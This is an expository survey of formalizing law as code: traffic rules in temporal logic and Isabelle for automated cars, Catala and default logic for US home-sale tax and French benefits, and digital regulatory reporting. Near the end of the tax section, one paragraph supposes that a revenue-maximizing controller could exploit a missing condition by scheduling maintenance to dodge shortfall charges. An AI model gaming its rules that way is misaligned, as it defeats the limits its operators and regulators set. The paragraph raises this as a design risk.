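Austria's code imposes nearly the same duty in JUSLINE's *§ 18 StVO 1960* (2024), and the Austrian Supreme Court has been more specific. According to JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1967/3/16 11Os5/67* (1967), a database entry on the court's case law, drivers must normally leave a gap of about the reaction distance, or more if circumstances require it. The formula gives the same distance when both cars have the same speed and brakes, because the last two terms cancel and only v·t remains. The court's test doesn't specify whose reaction time counts.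 At 108 km/h, a driver who needs one second to react must leave 30 m, while a controller that needs 0.3 seconds would have to leave only 9 m.

### Proving the distance check with Isabelle

The derivation above compares only where the two cars stop, but they can collide while both are still moving. Suppose the car behind is travelling at 30 m/s, reacts after one second and brakes at 10 m/s², while the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 25 m. With a starting gap of 26 m, only 14 m remain when the rear car begins to brake. It is then closing at 14 m/s and needs 16.3 m to match the front car's speed, so the cars collide. The true minimum is about 28.3 m.

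Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, dealt with such cases using Isabelle, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. They distinguished five possibilities by where the rear car stops relative to the front car's path, and proved for each whether a collision happens. From these proofs they built a checker that takes the gap, the speeds, the braking rates and the reaction time as input. They proved the checker sound and complete, meaning that it returns "safe" exactly when the two cars never touch.

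Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car in front can always brake harder than the one behind, so the simple formula is sufficient without the extra case. The proof also shows why they need this assumption, which someone who copied the formula with different braking rates might not notice.

Isabelle can generate program code automatically from proven definitions. Rizaldi and colleagues generated their whole monitor this way, so users have to trust the code generator but not a programmer who retyped the formulas. However, the proofs are about exact real numbers, while the program in their example used ordinary floating-point numbers, which are rounded. The proofs also assume that the cars drive in a straight line and brake at a constant rate, and they can't establish that "far enough to stop" in § 4(1) means what the checker computes.

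The same team formalized part of § 5(4), on overtaking. They treat codification, which puts the sentence into logic, as a separate step from concretization. They codified three duties:

- When a driver moves out, no vehicle behind may be in danger: G(BeginOvertaking ⇒ SafeDistanceRear).
- The driver must return to the right as soon as possible: G(Merging ⇔ SafeToReturn).
- The driver must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken: G(FinishOvertaking ⇒ SafeDistanceRear).

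The team had to do legal research to define "in danger" precisely. German case law allows a driver to move out even if a following driver then has to slow down, as long as the following driver can do so safely. The team therefore used the safe-distance checker for this predicate and did not forbid every disturbance.

They then tested a manoeuvre from an existing motion planner, the software that chooses a car's path. In the simulation, the ego car overtook at 16.7 m/s a car travelling at 11.1 m/s. It followed the first and third rules but broke the second. That rule used the sign ⇔, meaning "exactly when", so it required the car to begin its return as soon as the gap became safe, but the planner waited a little longer. When they weakened the formula to "return only when it is safe", the same manoeuvre passed.

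However, the weaker formula omits the duty to return soon, so a car that stayed in the left lane all day would satisfy it. A compromise in MTL is to require the car to begin its return within, say, five seconds of the gap becoming safe, though someone would have to justify the choice of five seconds.

### Choosing rules for a whole driving domain

A single rule is of limited use to a controller that must obey all of them. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, set out to cover a whole domain, which was a passenger car on a dual carriageway near a slip road. They first listed what they would leave out: pedestrians and cyclists, parking and breakdowns, indicators and lights, most road signs, and limited visibility. They then went through the code and treated each remaining rule in the same way:

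1. Split the rule into a premise, which describes when it applies, and a conclusion, which describes the required behaviour. If there is no premise, write "always".
2. Find every exception and add its negation to the premise.
3. Break the premise and conclusion down into predicates, or into further rules.

The ban on passing on the right shows why the second step matters. The conclusion is that a car must not be behind another vehicle, then to its right, and then in front of it. The premise includes the code's exceptions for lanes that branch off, acceleration lanes, dense traffic and, except on motorways, built-up areas. The section "Handling conflicts between rules and lawful exceptions" covers how to treat exceptions when rules conflict.

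Court rulings filled some of the gaps. A driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle, and one court had set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for them too. Case law also affected the structure of the rules. Rizaldi and colleagues had defined overtaking as moving out, passing and returning to the original lane, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 1968 that passing another vehicle is enough to count as overtaking.

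This difference creates a loophole in the earlier monitor, which discards any manoeuvre in which the car moves to the left lane and never returns. If a driver pulled out, forced someone to brake and then stayed on the left, the monitor would not count this as overtaking, so it would not apply the rule against endangering following traffic. Esterle and colleagues closed the loophole by requiring a safe distance to the rear at every lane change.

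For other terms they found neither a statutory figure nor a ruling. The exception for dense traffic applies when queues of vehicles have formed, and the two teams that formalized it defined this differently. For Esterle and colleagues, traffic is dense if at least eight other road users are within 20 m. Maierhofer and colleagues count the vehicles ahead in one lane. At least three of them form a queue at speeds up to 60 km/h, slow-moving traffic up to 30 km/h, and congestion up to 10 km/h. With three cars ahead at 50 km/h and nobody else nearby, Maierhofer's formula could allow a driver to pass on the right, while Esterle's would forbid it. The students who coded speed limits also differed in their interpretations, but these two teams were specialists who had studied the law.

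Esterle and colleagues left the formulas for lane choice and right of way to later work, so the set of rules was incomplete even within its limited scope. They also found a contradiction in the traffic code. Vehicles on the main carriageway have the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn, and the code doesn't make the merging rule an exception to the right-of-way rule.

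### Extending the method to intersections

Intersections have many more rules, and mistakes there cause many accidents. In Germany in 2019, 17.6% of car accidents involved mistakes over priority, compared with 16.1% caused by following too closely. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) applied the four-step method to stop signs, traffic lights, priority signs, left turns and the German rule that traffic from the right goes first when nothing else settles priority.

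The formalization turns priority into a comparison of numbers. Each sign has a value for each direction of travel. A priority road has a value of 4 or 5, an unsigned road 3, a "give way" sign 2 and a stop sign 1. The vehicle with the higher value goes first, and if the values are equal, the rule about traffic from the right applies. The rules are easy to adapt to another country's signs because only the table of sign values has to change.

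The rule for stop signs needs a duration, so it uses MTL:

G( PassingStopLine ∧ AtStopSign ∧ ¬TrafficLight ⇒ O( G[0,3]( StopLineAhead ∧ Standstill ) ) )

A car may cross the line only if it has earlier stood still for three seconds with the line less than 1 m ahead, where "still" means slower than 0.1 m/s. The legal text the paper quotes for the sign requires drivers to stop and give way but doesn't mention three seconds.

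The operator O has no time limit in this formula. On a journey with two stop signs, a proper stop at the first would therefore also satisfy the rule at the second. The paper avoids the problem by assuming that each scenario contains only one intersection. Applying the formula to a whole journey would require splitting the log or adding a time limit.

Formalization also required numerical thresholds for "endangering" another driver. A car that enters the area where two paths cross must not make the other vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more when that vehicle is within 15 m. The car must also leave the area at least one second before the other vehicle arrives, or wait until half a second after the other vehicle has left.

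The exclusions matter more here than on a motorway. The rules don't cover pedestrians, so a car that satisfied all the formulas could still hit someone on a crossing. They also leave out cyclists, buses, trams and signals from a police officer, and they assume that the car has a clear view of the whole intersection.

### Running the formulas on recorded driving

Researchers have tested these formulas on recordings of ordinary traffic, many of them filmed by drones. Software extracts each vehicle's path, then checks each vehicle in turn as the ego car. Two Chinese projects add to the German results. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (2024), Yu, Zhao and colleagues wrote MTL formulas for six articles of China's traffic regulations and ran them on recordings from congested motorways and four urban intersections. *SinD 2.0* (2026) is a newer set of intersection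 recordings from several Chinese cities, with traffic violations labeled.

| Source | Recordings | Formal rule | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues (2020) | German motorways, more than 2,500 vehicles | Safe distance | 37% of vehicles |
| | | Speed limits | 22% of vehicles |
| | | Any of eight rules | 63% of vehicles |
| Esterle and colleagues | Merging traffic in Germany and China | Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | About 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |
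| | | Safe distance to the rear when changing lane | About a quarter of lane changes |
| Maierhofer and colleagues (2022) | Two German intersections | Stop sign | About 10% of vehicles |
| Yu and colleagues | Congested Chinese motorways | Maximum and minimum speed | 95% of vehicles |
| | | Following distance | 84% of vehicles |
| | | Lane changes | 19% of lane changes |
| | Four Chinese intersections | Traffic lights | 10% of vehicles |
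| | | Right of way when turning | 2% of vehicles |
| *SinD 2.0* | Worst site, in Chongqing | Red light | 18% of motor vehicles |

The rows aren't directly comparable because some are based on vehicles and others on lane changes or time. A driver who follows too closely for two seconds out of a hundred adds one vehicle to a vehicle-based figure, but only 2% of that driver's time to a time-based one.

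Low breach rates can be misleading because a formula of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so drivers to whom a rule never applies count as obeying it. Most vehicles in the German intersection recordings never passed a stop sign, so the 10% that broke the stop rule are a much larger share of those that did pass one. Many of these violators rolled slowly across the line, and others stopped on it or just beyond it. On the motorways, no vehicle tried to stop or reverse, so every vehicle obeyed the bans on doing so. That result shows that the formulas raise no false alarms in normal traffic, but not that they would detect a real breach. For the intersection rules, Maierhofer and colleagues also built artificial scenarios with deliberate breaches.

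Very high violation rates usually point to a problem with the rule or its context. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a rate near 100% probably means an error in the formalization, and they used the recordings to find mistakes in their own predicates. In the Chinese motorway data, the speed formula requires at least 100 km/h in the left of two lanes, but traffic was so congested that hardly anyone could drive that fast. The monitor flagged one car travelling at 55.5 km/h with 19.7 m to the vehicle ahead, although the minimum gap was 50 m. The formula follows the text of the regulation, but a controller that had to satisfy it could not drive lawfully in a traffic jam. Recordings can reveal this problem before the controller is built.

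The number of violations found also depends on parameters that the traffic code doesn't specify. Esterle and colleagues found many more breaches of the safe distance than an earlier test of a similar formula did, and they attribute the difference to including a one-second reaction time.

The 37% of drivers who broke the German distance rule did so under generous assumptions, which required a gap of only 11.1 m between two cars at 108 km/h. Differences in speed may explain some of the breaches. A car at 126 km/h approaching one at 108 km/h needs about 29 m under the same parameters, and a driver about to overtake will often come closer than that for a moment. The formula counts a breach if the gap is too short at a single time step, but police look at a longer stretch of road. According to Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, a chapter for lawyers on safe distance, police video usually shows at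 least 300 to 400 m of driving, which takes 10 to 13 seconds at 108 km/h. Most of these breaches might therefore not lead to a fine, though many drivers clearly leave less room than they would need in an emergency stop.

Yu and colleagues also use recorded driving, but to choose the thresholds. They argue that it is hard to persuade drivers that they have broken a vague rule if most others do the same. China, for example, bans driving on the line between lanes, but a driver has to cross it to change lanes. In 99% of the recorded lane changes, the vehicle crossed the line in less than six seconds, so they set the limit at six seconds. For duties not to "impede" or "interfere with" others, they looked for signs that another driver had to react, such as braking harder than 0.7 m/s², a figure from a United Nations regulation on when brake lights should come on.

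A threshold fitted to what most people do can't be used to show that most people drive unlawfully. It also separates compliant from non-compliant manoeuvres poorly when drivers vary. For lane changes, the chosen threshold flagged 160 manoeuvres in the tuning data that met the team's own criteria for compliance, and missed 8 that did not. Many of the lane changes counted as breaches in the table may therefore have disturbed nobody.

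The recordings are still useful for checking the three seconds that Maierhofer and colleagues give a driver to restore a safe gap after a cut-in begins. The crossing times averaged about 2.8 seconds, so if German drivers change lanes at a similar pace, the allowance runs out almost as soon as the other vehicle is fully in the lane.

### Coverage in other countries

Nobody has yet published a complete traffic code as formulas. Manas and colleagues report that formalizing a whole code takes so much work that researchers usually start with a subset, such as motorway driving or simple intersections. In China's regulations, for example, Yu and colleagues counted 49 articles in the chapter on road traffic, 25 of which concern driving motor vehicles. These 25 split into 93 separate rules, and the team tested formulas for six articles.

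In Britain, *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) responded to a government proposal to test automated lane-keeping systems for compliance with traffic rules. McLachlan and colleagues rewrote legal text as structured English, then as Boolean logic, and drew the result as a flow chart that programmers and lawyers can both follow. The survey by Manas and colleagues describes a project to create a digital British Highway Code using timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. In the United States, where traffic law varies by state, the Federal Highway Administration began a prototype database of regulations for self-driving cars in 2021.

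Yu and colleagues believe that countries' traffic laws differ mainly in their thresholds, so one set of formulas could serve many countries. The rules on following distance only partly support this. Germany and Austria both use an open-ended standard, which the same formula can express with different parameters. China's regulations set a minimum of 50 m at speeds below 100 km/h, so the formula for that rule needs no reaction time or braking rate. Some duties also have no counterpart in other codes. For example, the Vienna Convention doesn't include Germany's rule on merging in turn.

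The most recent work tries to reduce manual labour. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, argue that rule bases that experts write in temporal logic cost too much to build and update when the law changes. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the road conditions in which it applies. They reduced 5,897 recorded traffic scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of conditions, and used a language model to work out what a car must and must not do in each. They also built a map layer of legal requirements for nine robotaxi regions in China and the United States. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program. The section "Drafting with language models and checking the result against the law" discusses how far such translations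 can be trusted.

In *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025), the Munich group behind the German formulas objects that manufacturers typically leave traffic rules implicit in many parts of a car's software. The group wants one explicit, central set of rules, with formal methods to ensure that the car obeys it. A central set would also be easier to update when the law changes. Germany last changed its road traffic code in January 2026, and a manufacturer whose rules are spread through the software would first have to find every place the change affects.

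## Formalizing tax and benefit law

Tax and benefit law looks easier to formalize than traffic law, because most of it consists of numbers, dates and defined categories, and the result is usually an amount of money. Governments have automated these calculations for decades, sometimes with serious errors. *Catala*, the paper on the programming language of that name, gives two examples. The French military, which has 174 bonuses and supplements, had to scrap a payroll system that paid some families three cents and left others with huge debts to the state. In the United States, a programming error at the tax authority caused nearly a million people to receive the wrong Covid relief payment or none.

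The main difficulty in formalizing tax and benefit law is that legislators state a general rule first and put the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Vague terms are only a small part of the problem.

### The exemption for home sales

Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code exempts some of the profit from selling a main home from income tax. Merigoux and colleagues use it as their test case because one of their lawyers considered it among the hardest sections of the code. The table covers the core provisions of Section 121.

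| Provision | Content | Effect on other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Exempts the gain if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the five years before the sale | Base rule |
| (b)(1) | Caps the exempt gain at $250,000 | Limits (a) |
| (b)(2)(A) | Raises the cap to $500,000 for a couple filing a joint tax return, if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test and (b)(3) bars neither | Replaces the number in (b)(1) |
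| (b)(2)(B) | Gives other joint filers the sum of the caps they would have had if unmarried | Applies (b)(1) again to imagined facts |
| (b)(3) | Bars a seller who used the exemption for another sale in the previous two years | Cancels (a) |
| (b)(4) | Raises the cap to $500,000 for some surviving spouses | Replaces the number in (b)(1) and applies (b)(2)(A) to an earlier date |

Suppose a single seller meets the conditions in (a) and makes a gain of $300,000. The exemption covers $250,000, so the seller pays tax on $50,000. A couple that qualifies under (b)(2)(A) owes no tax on the same gain. Someone who stopped reading after (a) would exempt the single seller's whole gain, and someone who stopped after (b)(1) would tax the couple on $50,000.

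In most programming languages, the natural way to code the cap is to test the special cases first and leave the general rule until last:

```
if surviving_spouse_qualifies then $500,000
else if couple_qualifies then $500,000
else $250,000
```

This gives the right answers, but the programmer has to find every exception before writing the first line, and the code no longer follows the order of the statute. That makes it harder for a lawyer to check. When Congress adds an exception, the programmer has to work out where in the chain it belongs. The chain also uses the first condition that fits, so it hides cases where two exceptions apply and the statute doesn't settle which one prevails.

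### Default logic

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. "Every seller has a cap of $250,000" and "a qualifying couple has a cap of $500,000" therefore contradict each other as soon as a qualifying couple sells a home. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, lets a reasoner draw a conclusion provisionally and withdraw it when new facts come in. A default has three parts:

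a : b / c

It means: if a holds, and b is consistent with everything known, then conclude c. The two caps become

- sale meets (a) : cap is $250,000 / cap is $250,000
- couple qualifies : cap is $500,000 / cap is $500,000

Only the $250,000 default applies to a single seller. Either default could apply to a qualifying couple, but applying one makes the other inconsistent with what has been concluded. Both outcomes are valid in Reiter's logic. Prioritized default logic adds a ranking, so a coder can put the couple's default above the general one and get a single answer.

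Sarah Lawsky, an American tax-law scholar, argued in *A Logic for Statutes* (2018) that this prioritized form suits statutes best. Its main practical advantage is that it keeps the general rule and each exception separate, as they are in the legal text. Ranking the rules still requires legal judgment. The ranking is easy in section 121, because (b)(2)(A) expressly substitutes one number for another, but a statute may contain two exceptions without indicating which prevails.

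### How Catala handles exceptions

The Catala project grew out of Lawsky's work, and she was one of the lawyers who helped design the language. Catala keeps each paragraph of law next to its code.

The coder first declares the data that the statute assumes, such as the seller's periods of ownership and residence. This brings out details that are easy to miss. For example, a Treasury regulation counts two years as 730 days, and the two periods don't have to overlap. Someone who owned a home from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2021 passes the ownership test a day before the second anniversary, because 2020 was a leap year.

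With shorter names than in the original, the code for the cap looks like this:

```
scope HomeSale:
  definition cap equals $250,000

  exception
  definition cap under condition
    couple_qualifies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

A scope groups related definitions and works like a function. The first definition has no condition, so it applies unless an exception overrides it. Another definition sets the exempt gain to the smaller of the gain and the cap.

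Internally, Catala turns the definitions of each variable into a "default term", written ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩. Here e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, j is the condition for the base rule and c is its value. The program evaluates the exceptions first.

| Exceptions that apply | Condition j | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | True | c |
| None | False | Empty |
| Exactly one | Not evaluated | The value of that exception |
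| Two or more | Not evaluated | Conflict error, and the program stops |

The cap becomes

⟨ ⟨ | couple_qualifies :- $500,000 ⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩

For a single seller, the inner term is empty because it has no exceptions of its own and its condition is false. The outer term therefore has no exception that applies, and its condition is true, so the result is $250,000. For a qualifying couple, the inner term gives $500,000 and the program never evaluates the base rule. Coders can also write exceptions to exceptions, which Merigoux and colleagues found in real statutes, though rarely.

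An empty result inside a list of exceptions means that the exception doesn't apply, but if the whole term is empty, the program stops because no rule supplies a value. Suppose a coder wrote a cap of $250,000 for single returns and $500,000 for qualifying couples, with no general case. The program would stop when given a couple who didn't qualify, and the coder would learn that the rule for other joint returns, (b)(2)(B), was missing.

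These errors reveal only some coding mistakes, and only when someone runs the program on facts that trigger them. If the coder leaves out the keyword "exception", the compiler still accepts the two definitions of the cap, and the program fails only when it is run for a qualifying couple. Yes-or-no conditions never cause an empty result, because Catala treats them as false unless a rule makes them true. If the coder forgets one of the ways to meet a condition, the program therefore returns "no" without warning in cases that meet it only in that way. A similar assumption caused the problem with abandoned infants in the British Nationality Act program.

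For each step of a calculation, Catala can also print the definition it applied and the provision that the definition came from. In one example, the seller has owned the home for 1,461 days and made a gain of $350,000. The log traces the ownership test and the gain before the cap to (a), and the final $250,000 to (b)(1).

### Adding the surviving spouse

Now suppose that a widow sells the family home 18 months after her husband's death, with a gain of $450,000. The code above gives her a cap of $250,000, so she would pay tax on $200,000. Under (b)(4), her cap is $500,000 if she is unmarried, sells within two years of the death, and the couple met the conditions of (b)(2)(A) immediately before it. The most direct way to code this is to add another exception and leave the existing lines alone:

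```
  exception
  definition cap under condition
    seller_is_unmarried_survivor and
    sale_date <= death_date + 2 year and
    couple_qualified_on of death_date
  consequence equals $500,000
```

The widow now owes no tax on the sale. If she had waited 25 months to sell, the exception would not apply and she would again pay tax on $200,000. The last condition takes a date as input because the couple's five-year period must end at the death, not the sale.

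The new exception can conflict with the earlier one. A surviving spouse can usually file a joint return for the year of the death, so a widow who sells later that year may qualify under both provisions. Both give her $500,000, so her tax is the same either way, but the program stops because two exceptions apply. The coder then has to rank them or narrow one. The chain of "if" and "else" would have returned $500,000 without revealing the overlap.

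Merigoux and colleagues instead wrote a block that applies only to a surviving spouse who sells within two years. It repeats the whole calculation with the date of death in place of the date of sale, and sets the cap to $500,000. The version printed with their paper never checks whether the couple met the conditions of (b)(2)(A). It has a field for data about the deceased spouse but doesn't use it. A widower whose wife had never lived in the house would therefore get the higher cap, although both spouses must meet the residence test.

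The printed code for joint returns also has a copying error that fills in the second spouse's periods of residence from the first spouse's record. Suppose only the first spouse lived in the home and the couple made a gain of $400,000. The program treats both spouses as having lived there and exempts the whole gain. Under (b)(2)(B), the couple can exclude only the $250,000 that the first spouse could have excluded alone, so they should pay tax on $150,000. Fixing the copied line wouldn't be enough, because the code for (b)(2)(B) adds $250,000 for each spouse without checking whether that spouse qualifies.

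This project had better working conditions than most of the coding experiments with students. Specialists in US tax law sat with the programmers for four two-hour sessions, which produced about 350 lines, including the legal text, and covered roughly 15% of the section. Each paragraph of law was right above its code. The errors still ended up in the code, and a single test with one resident spouse would have exposed the copying slip. Given these errors, the team's forecast that a small group could formalize the entire Internal Revenue Code in a few years seems optimistic unless it allows plenty of time for testing.

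The team also showed the code for (a) to 15 law students in Paris and asked whether they could certify that it implemented the law exactly. The answers were mixed. Merigoux and colleagues attribute this to the students' unfamiliarity with American tax law, but some reluctance to certify the code seems sensible given the slips in the later paragraphs.

### The parts of the compiler with a proof

Even if the Catala code matches the law, the compiler could introduce errors when translating it. The compiler first collects the definitions and exceptions for each variable, puts the calculations in a workable order, and turns scopes into functions. It then replaces the default terms with constructs that ordinary programming languages have and generates code in a language such as OCaml.

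The team used F\*, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle, to verify the translation step that replaces default terms, because it seemed the easiest place to make a subtle mistake. The proof took one person a month and is about 3,500 lines long. It shows that if a calculation in the default calculus (Catala's internal language) produces a value, the translated program produces the matching value.

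The team initially misjudged even this short translation. They expected to prove the usual kind of theorem, in which each step of the original program corresponds to some number of steps in the translation, but this was false because the translated program postpones evaluating exceptions. They proved instead that the translations before and after each step eventually reach a common form, which is enough to guarantee the final value.

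The proof doesn't cover all features of the language. The team wrote the working compiler separately from the proof and compared about 100 lines of the two versions side by side. Rizaldi and colleagues instead generated their traffic monitor from their proof.

COHUBICOL's review of Catala records the project's stated aim of "semantic equivalence with the law itself". The proof shows only that one translation step preserves the meaning of the code, so even a flawless compiler would reproduce the surviving-spouse error.

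### French family benefits

To test Catala on a complete body of rules, the team formalized the calculation of French family benefits, which the state pays to households with dependent children. The program first works out which children count. It then computes a base amount from the household's income, its location and a coefficient that the government updates every year. Further rules adjust the amount for shared custody, for children in the care of social services, and for families just past an age or income threshold. These rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and from executive orders. The Catala version contains 83 rules and definitions and runs to about 1,500 lines, including the legal text.

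The team compared its results with the government's public benefits calculator and found no differences. They couldn't compare cases in which a child was in the care of social services, because the calculator didn't offer that option, but its source code was available through an open-source project called OpenFisca. When they read the 365 lines of Python for family benefits, they found that the code left out an exception in article L755-12 of the Social Security Code, under which the income cap doesn't apply to families with one child in overseas territories. OpenFisca corrected the code after the team reported the mistake.

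The bug was in a calculator that gives the public an estimate, and there is no evidence that the agency's payment system shared it. The team's test cases had all passed. They found the bug through a comparison of the source code, and they had a reason to look because they were formalizing the law article by article. A test suite would have caught it only if it had included an overseas family with one child and a high income, and a person who thinks of that case probably already knows about the exception.

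Existing code can't always be read. The same project later turned to housing benefits, which the family-benefit agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), also pays. In slides about this work, Merigoux (2022) counts six modes of calculation, four formulas and 80 pages of published details. The team wanted to compare the code of the agency's two systems with the law. One system dated from about 1997 and was written in COBOL, and the team found its published code unreadable. The other was written in a proprietary language, and its code was unpublished. The team gave up on the comparison and wrote their own code from the law.

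### Mlang and the French income tax

The French tax agency, the Direction générale des Finances publiques (DGFiP), has a similar problem with old code. Its income-tax program has about 80,000 lines in a language the agency designed for itself in 1990 and another 6,000 lines of hand-written C, which manipulate tens of thousands of shared variables. Only a handful of experts can maintain the program.

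*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2021) presents Mlang, an open-source replacement for the compiler used by the French tax agency, the DGFiP. The team reverse-engineered the agency's old language and gave each construct a precise mathematical meaning. Mlang makes the hand-written workarounds in C unnecessary and can translate the tax program into modern languages such as Python. The team validated it against the DGFiP's test suite, which is private, so outsiders can't repeat the check. By 2021 the agency was officially moving its production system to Mlang.

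Mlang and Catala solve different problems. Mlang provides a reliable compiler for the existing tax program, so the agency doesn't have to translate the tax code again. If the program misapplies an article of law, the compiler will preserve the mistake. Publishing the program does little to expose such mistakes. A French article from 2022, also titled *Catala*, reprints 17 lines of the published code for the 2020 income tax and concludes that it is impossible to tell which article of law they implement.

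### How far the French agencies have gone

Catala still seems experimental at both agencies. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (March 2026) lists two completed proofs of concept, one with the CNAF and one with the DGFiP, but mentions no use of Catala for actual tax assessments or benefit payments. The DGFiP's adoption of Mlang is a firmer commitment, but it changes how the agency runs its existing rules without replacing them with a translation that lawyers can compare with the statute.

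Turning a proof of concept into a working service is a large step. Catala's official guide advises agencies that a production program must cover every situation the law describes, even if most users have simple cases. The agency also has to update the program whenever the law changes and run it alongside systems that may be decades old.

Public calculators are easier to introduce because they can leave out rare cases, and a wrong estimate doesn't by itself change what anyone receives. Publicodes, another rule-writing language from France, is already used for several million simulations a month, including on government-backed sites about labour law and running a business.

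A better program would also not fix errors in the information that claimants provide, which are one of the largest sources of error in benefit payments. If a claimant reports the wrong income, even a perfect translation of the law will compute the wrong benefit. Ray and Dessigny (2026), in *les indus et erreurs de la Caisse nationale des allocations familiales*, a report for the French parliament, put the errors linked to information from claimants at €6.8 billion for 2024, or 8.5% of the payments that the estimate covered. This figure adds overpayments and underpayments together, so it is not the net cost to the state, and it counts only errors that remained after the agency's checks.

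The agency has made some progress by improving its data. In May 2026 France's Court of Auditors certified the family-benefit system's accounts, with reservations. The last accounts it had certified were those for 2021. Ray and Dessigny attribute this progress partly to a reform that gives the agency more reliable information about the incomes of people who claim two of its main benefits.

### From computing an amount to limiting a controller

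The section 121 program works from settled facts, such as the date of the sale and the size of the gain, whereas a controller has to act before such facts exist. The program even takes as given whether the exemption applied to an earlier sale, which is itself a question under section 121.

Suppose a single homeowner has owned and lived in a home for 700 days and could sell it today at a gain of $300,000. If no other exception applies, the whole gain would be taxable, but if the owner waited another 30 days and sold at the same gain, only $50,000 would be. The program can compute both results from the two sale dates, but it can't predict whether the price will fall in the meantime. Section 121 doesn't prohibit either choice and only changes the tax owed.

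Some rules for a grid battery have the same form. If the battery delivers less energy than its operator promised, a market rule may set a charge based on the shortfall, with exceptions for faults on the grid. Catala would suit this calculation well. A specification could then use the result inside a temporal formula such as

G( ShortfallCharge = 0 )

To verify the formula, the world model has to predict how much energy the battery will deliver after each possible action. The team also has to decide whether the law requires this limit. If the market rules only charge operators for shortfalls, an operator may sometimes lawfully fall short and pay the charge, so a ban would be stricter than the law.

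Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In Merigoux and colleagues' benchmarks, a compiled program about as complex as section 121 ran in half a millisecond. Conflict errors, which occur when two exceptions apply at once, need more care. A tax office can set a case aside until a programmer fixes the rule, but a battery controller may have to act within a second. Before putting the controller into service, its developers should therefore search for facts that would cause a conflict, and define a safe action in case they miss some.

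Coding errors also become more dangerous when the formal rules apply to a controller that maximizes revenue. A missing condition in a tax program gives the wrong result to households that happen to be in the situation it should have covered, but a controller can create that situation to increase its revenue. For example, if the rules waive the shortfall charge during maintenance but omit the requirement that the maintenance be necessary, the controller could learn to schedule maintenance for the hours when it expects to fall short.

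## Formalizing financial reporting, exchange and trading rules

Some financial rules are calculations much like those in tax law, while others depend on what a trader intended. Reporting rules determine which facts a firm must send to a regulator and how it computes them. Matching rules determine which buyer on an exchange trades with which seller. Conduct rules, such as the ban on market manipulation, limit what traders may do and are the hardest of the three to formalize.

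### The British trial of executable reporting rules

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) receives about 500,000 scheduled reports a year, according to its *Digital regulatory reporting*. Each firm has to interpret the reporting instructions and build or buy software that follows them. Many firms therefore pay for the same work, and their reports are not always consistent.

In November 2017, the FCA and the Bank of England held a two-week event to test whether a regulator could publish its instructions as code. Participants turned a requirement from the FCA's Handbook into a program that fetched the necessary figures from a simulated firm. They then changed the rule, and the firm's software automatically followed the new version. The FCA's *Model driven machine executable regulatory reporting TechSprint* acknowledges that the test covered only a small subset of the reporting rules.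 It also describes the benefit as removing ambiguity for firms without removing judgement.

A six-month pilot with six banks followed in 2018. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* describes how specialists and engineers coded two rules in JavaScript:

- At most 15% of the mortgages a firm sells may exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income.
- A bank's core capital must be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets at all times.

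Both are numeric limits, but they are more complicated than a speed limit. The mortgage rule applies to all the loans together. A bank that has sold 1,000 mortgages is allowed 150 above the threshold, so whether it can grant another large loan depends on the rest of its lending. The capital rule applies continuously, but banks typically report monthly or quarterly, so a check on those reports would miss a shortfall that lasted a few days between them. The prototype, which used only synthetic data, let regulators run the check whenever they wanted. It sent the code to each bank's computer, which ran it on the bank's data and returned only the result.

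The participants concluded that even instructions meant to be unambiguous often lack the detail that code needs, so a person has to add assumptions. They traced misunderstandings to four kinds of faulty definition: those that cover too much, cover too little, use undefined terms, or are clear but require information the firm doesn't have. For example, a lender that stores only a couple's joint income can't apply a rule about the higher earner's income, however well the rule is drafted.

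Each firm is currently responsible for its own interpretation of the rules. If a regulator or an industry body wrote the code for everyone, it would be unclear who was liable for an error in it. Some rules also depend too much on a firm's circumstances for a single interpretation to fit.

A second pilot in 2019 found no existing product that met all the requirements. According to the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, a large firm spent an average of £450,000 a year producing mortgage reports and £700,000 changing them, not counting technology. Even so, the business case for automating mortgage reports alone was weak. Accounting reports were harder to automate because firms often adjust the totals by hand, and central code can't reproduce those adjustments. The most promising test involved derivatives, where the team coded four data points for two reports and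 linked them to test files of operational data from firms.

Neither pilot produced a live system. The Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2* records that its engagement ended with the proof of concept. The FCA moved on to standardizing data definitions, which it regards as a foundation for executable rules.

### The derivatives industry's shared code

The industry has gone further than the British regulators. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, runs a separate project, also called Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR). Its members agree on an interpretation of the reporting rules and publish it as code that any firm can use. The code uses the Common Domain Model to describe derivatives trades in a standard form, and rules written in a language called Rune to turn those descriptions into the fields of a report.

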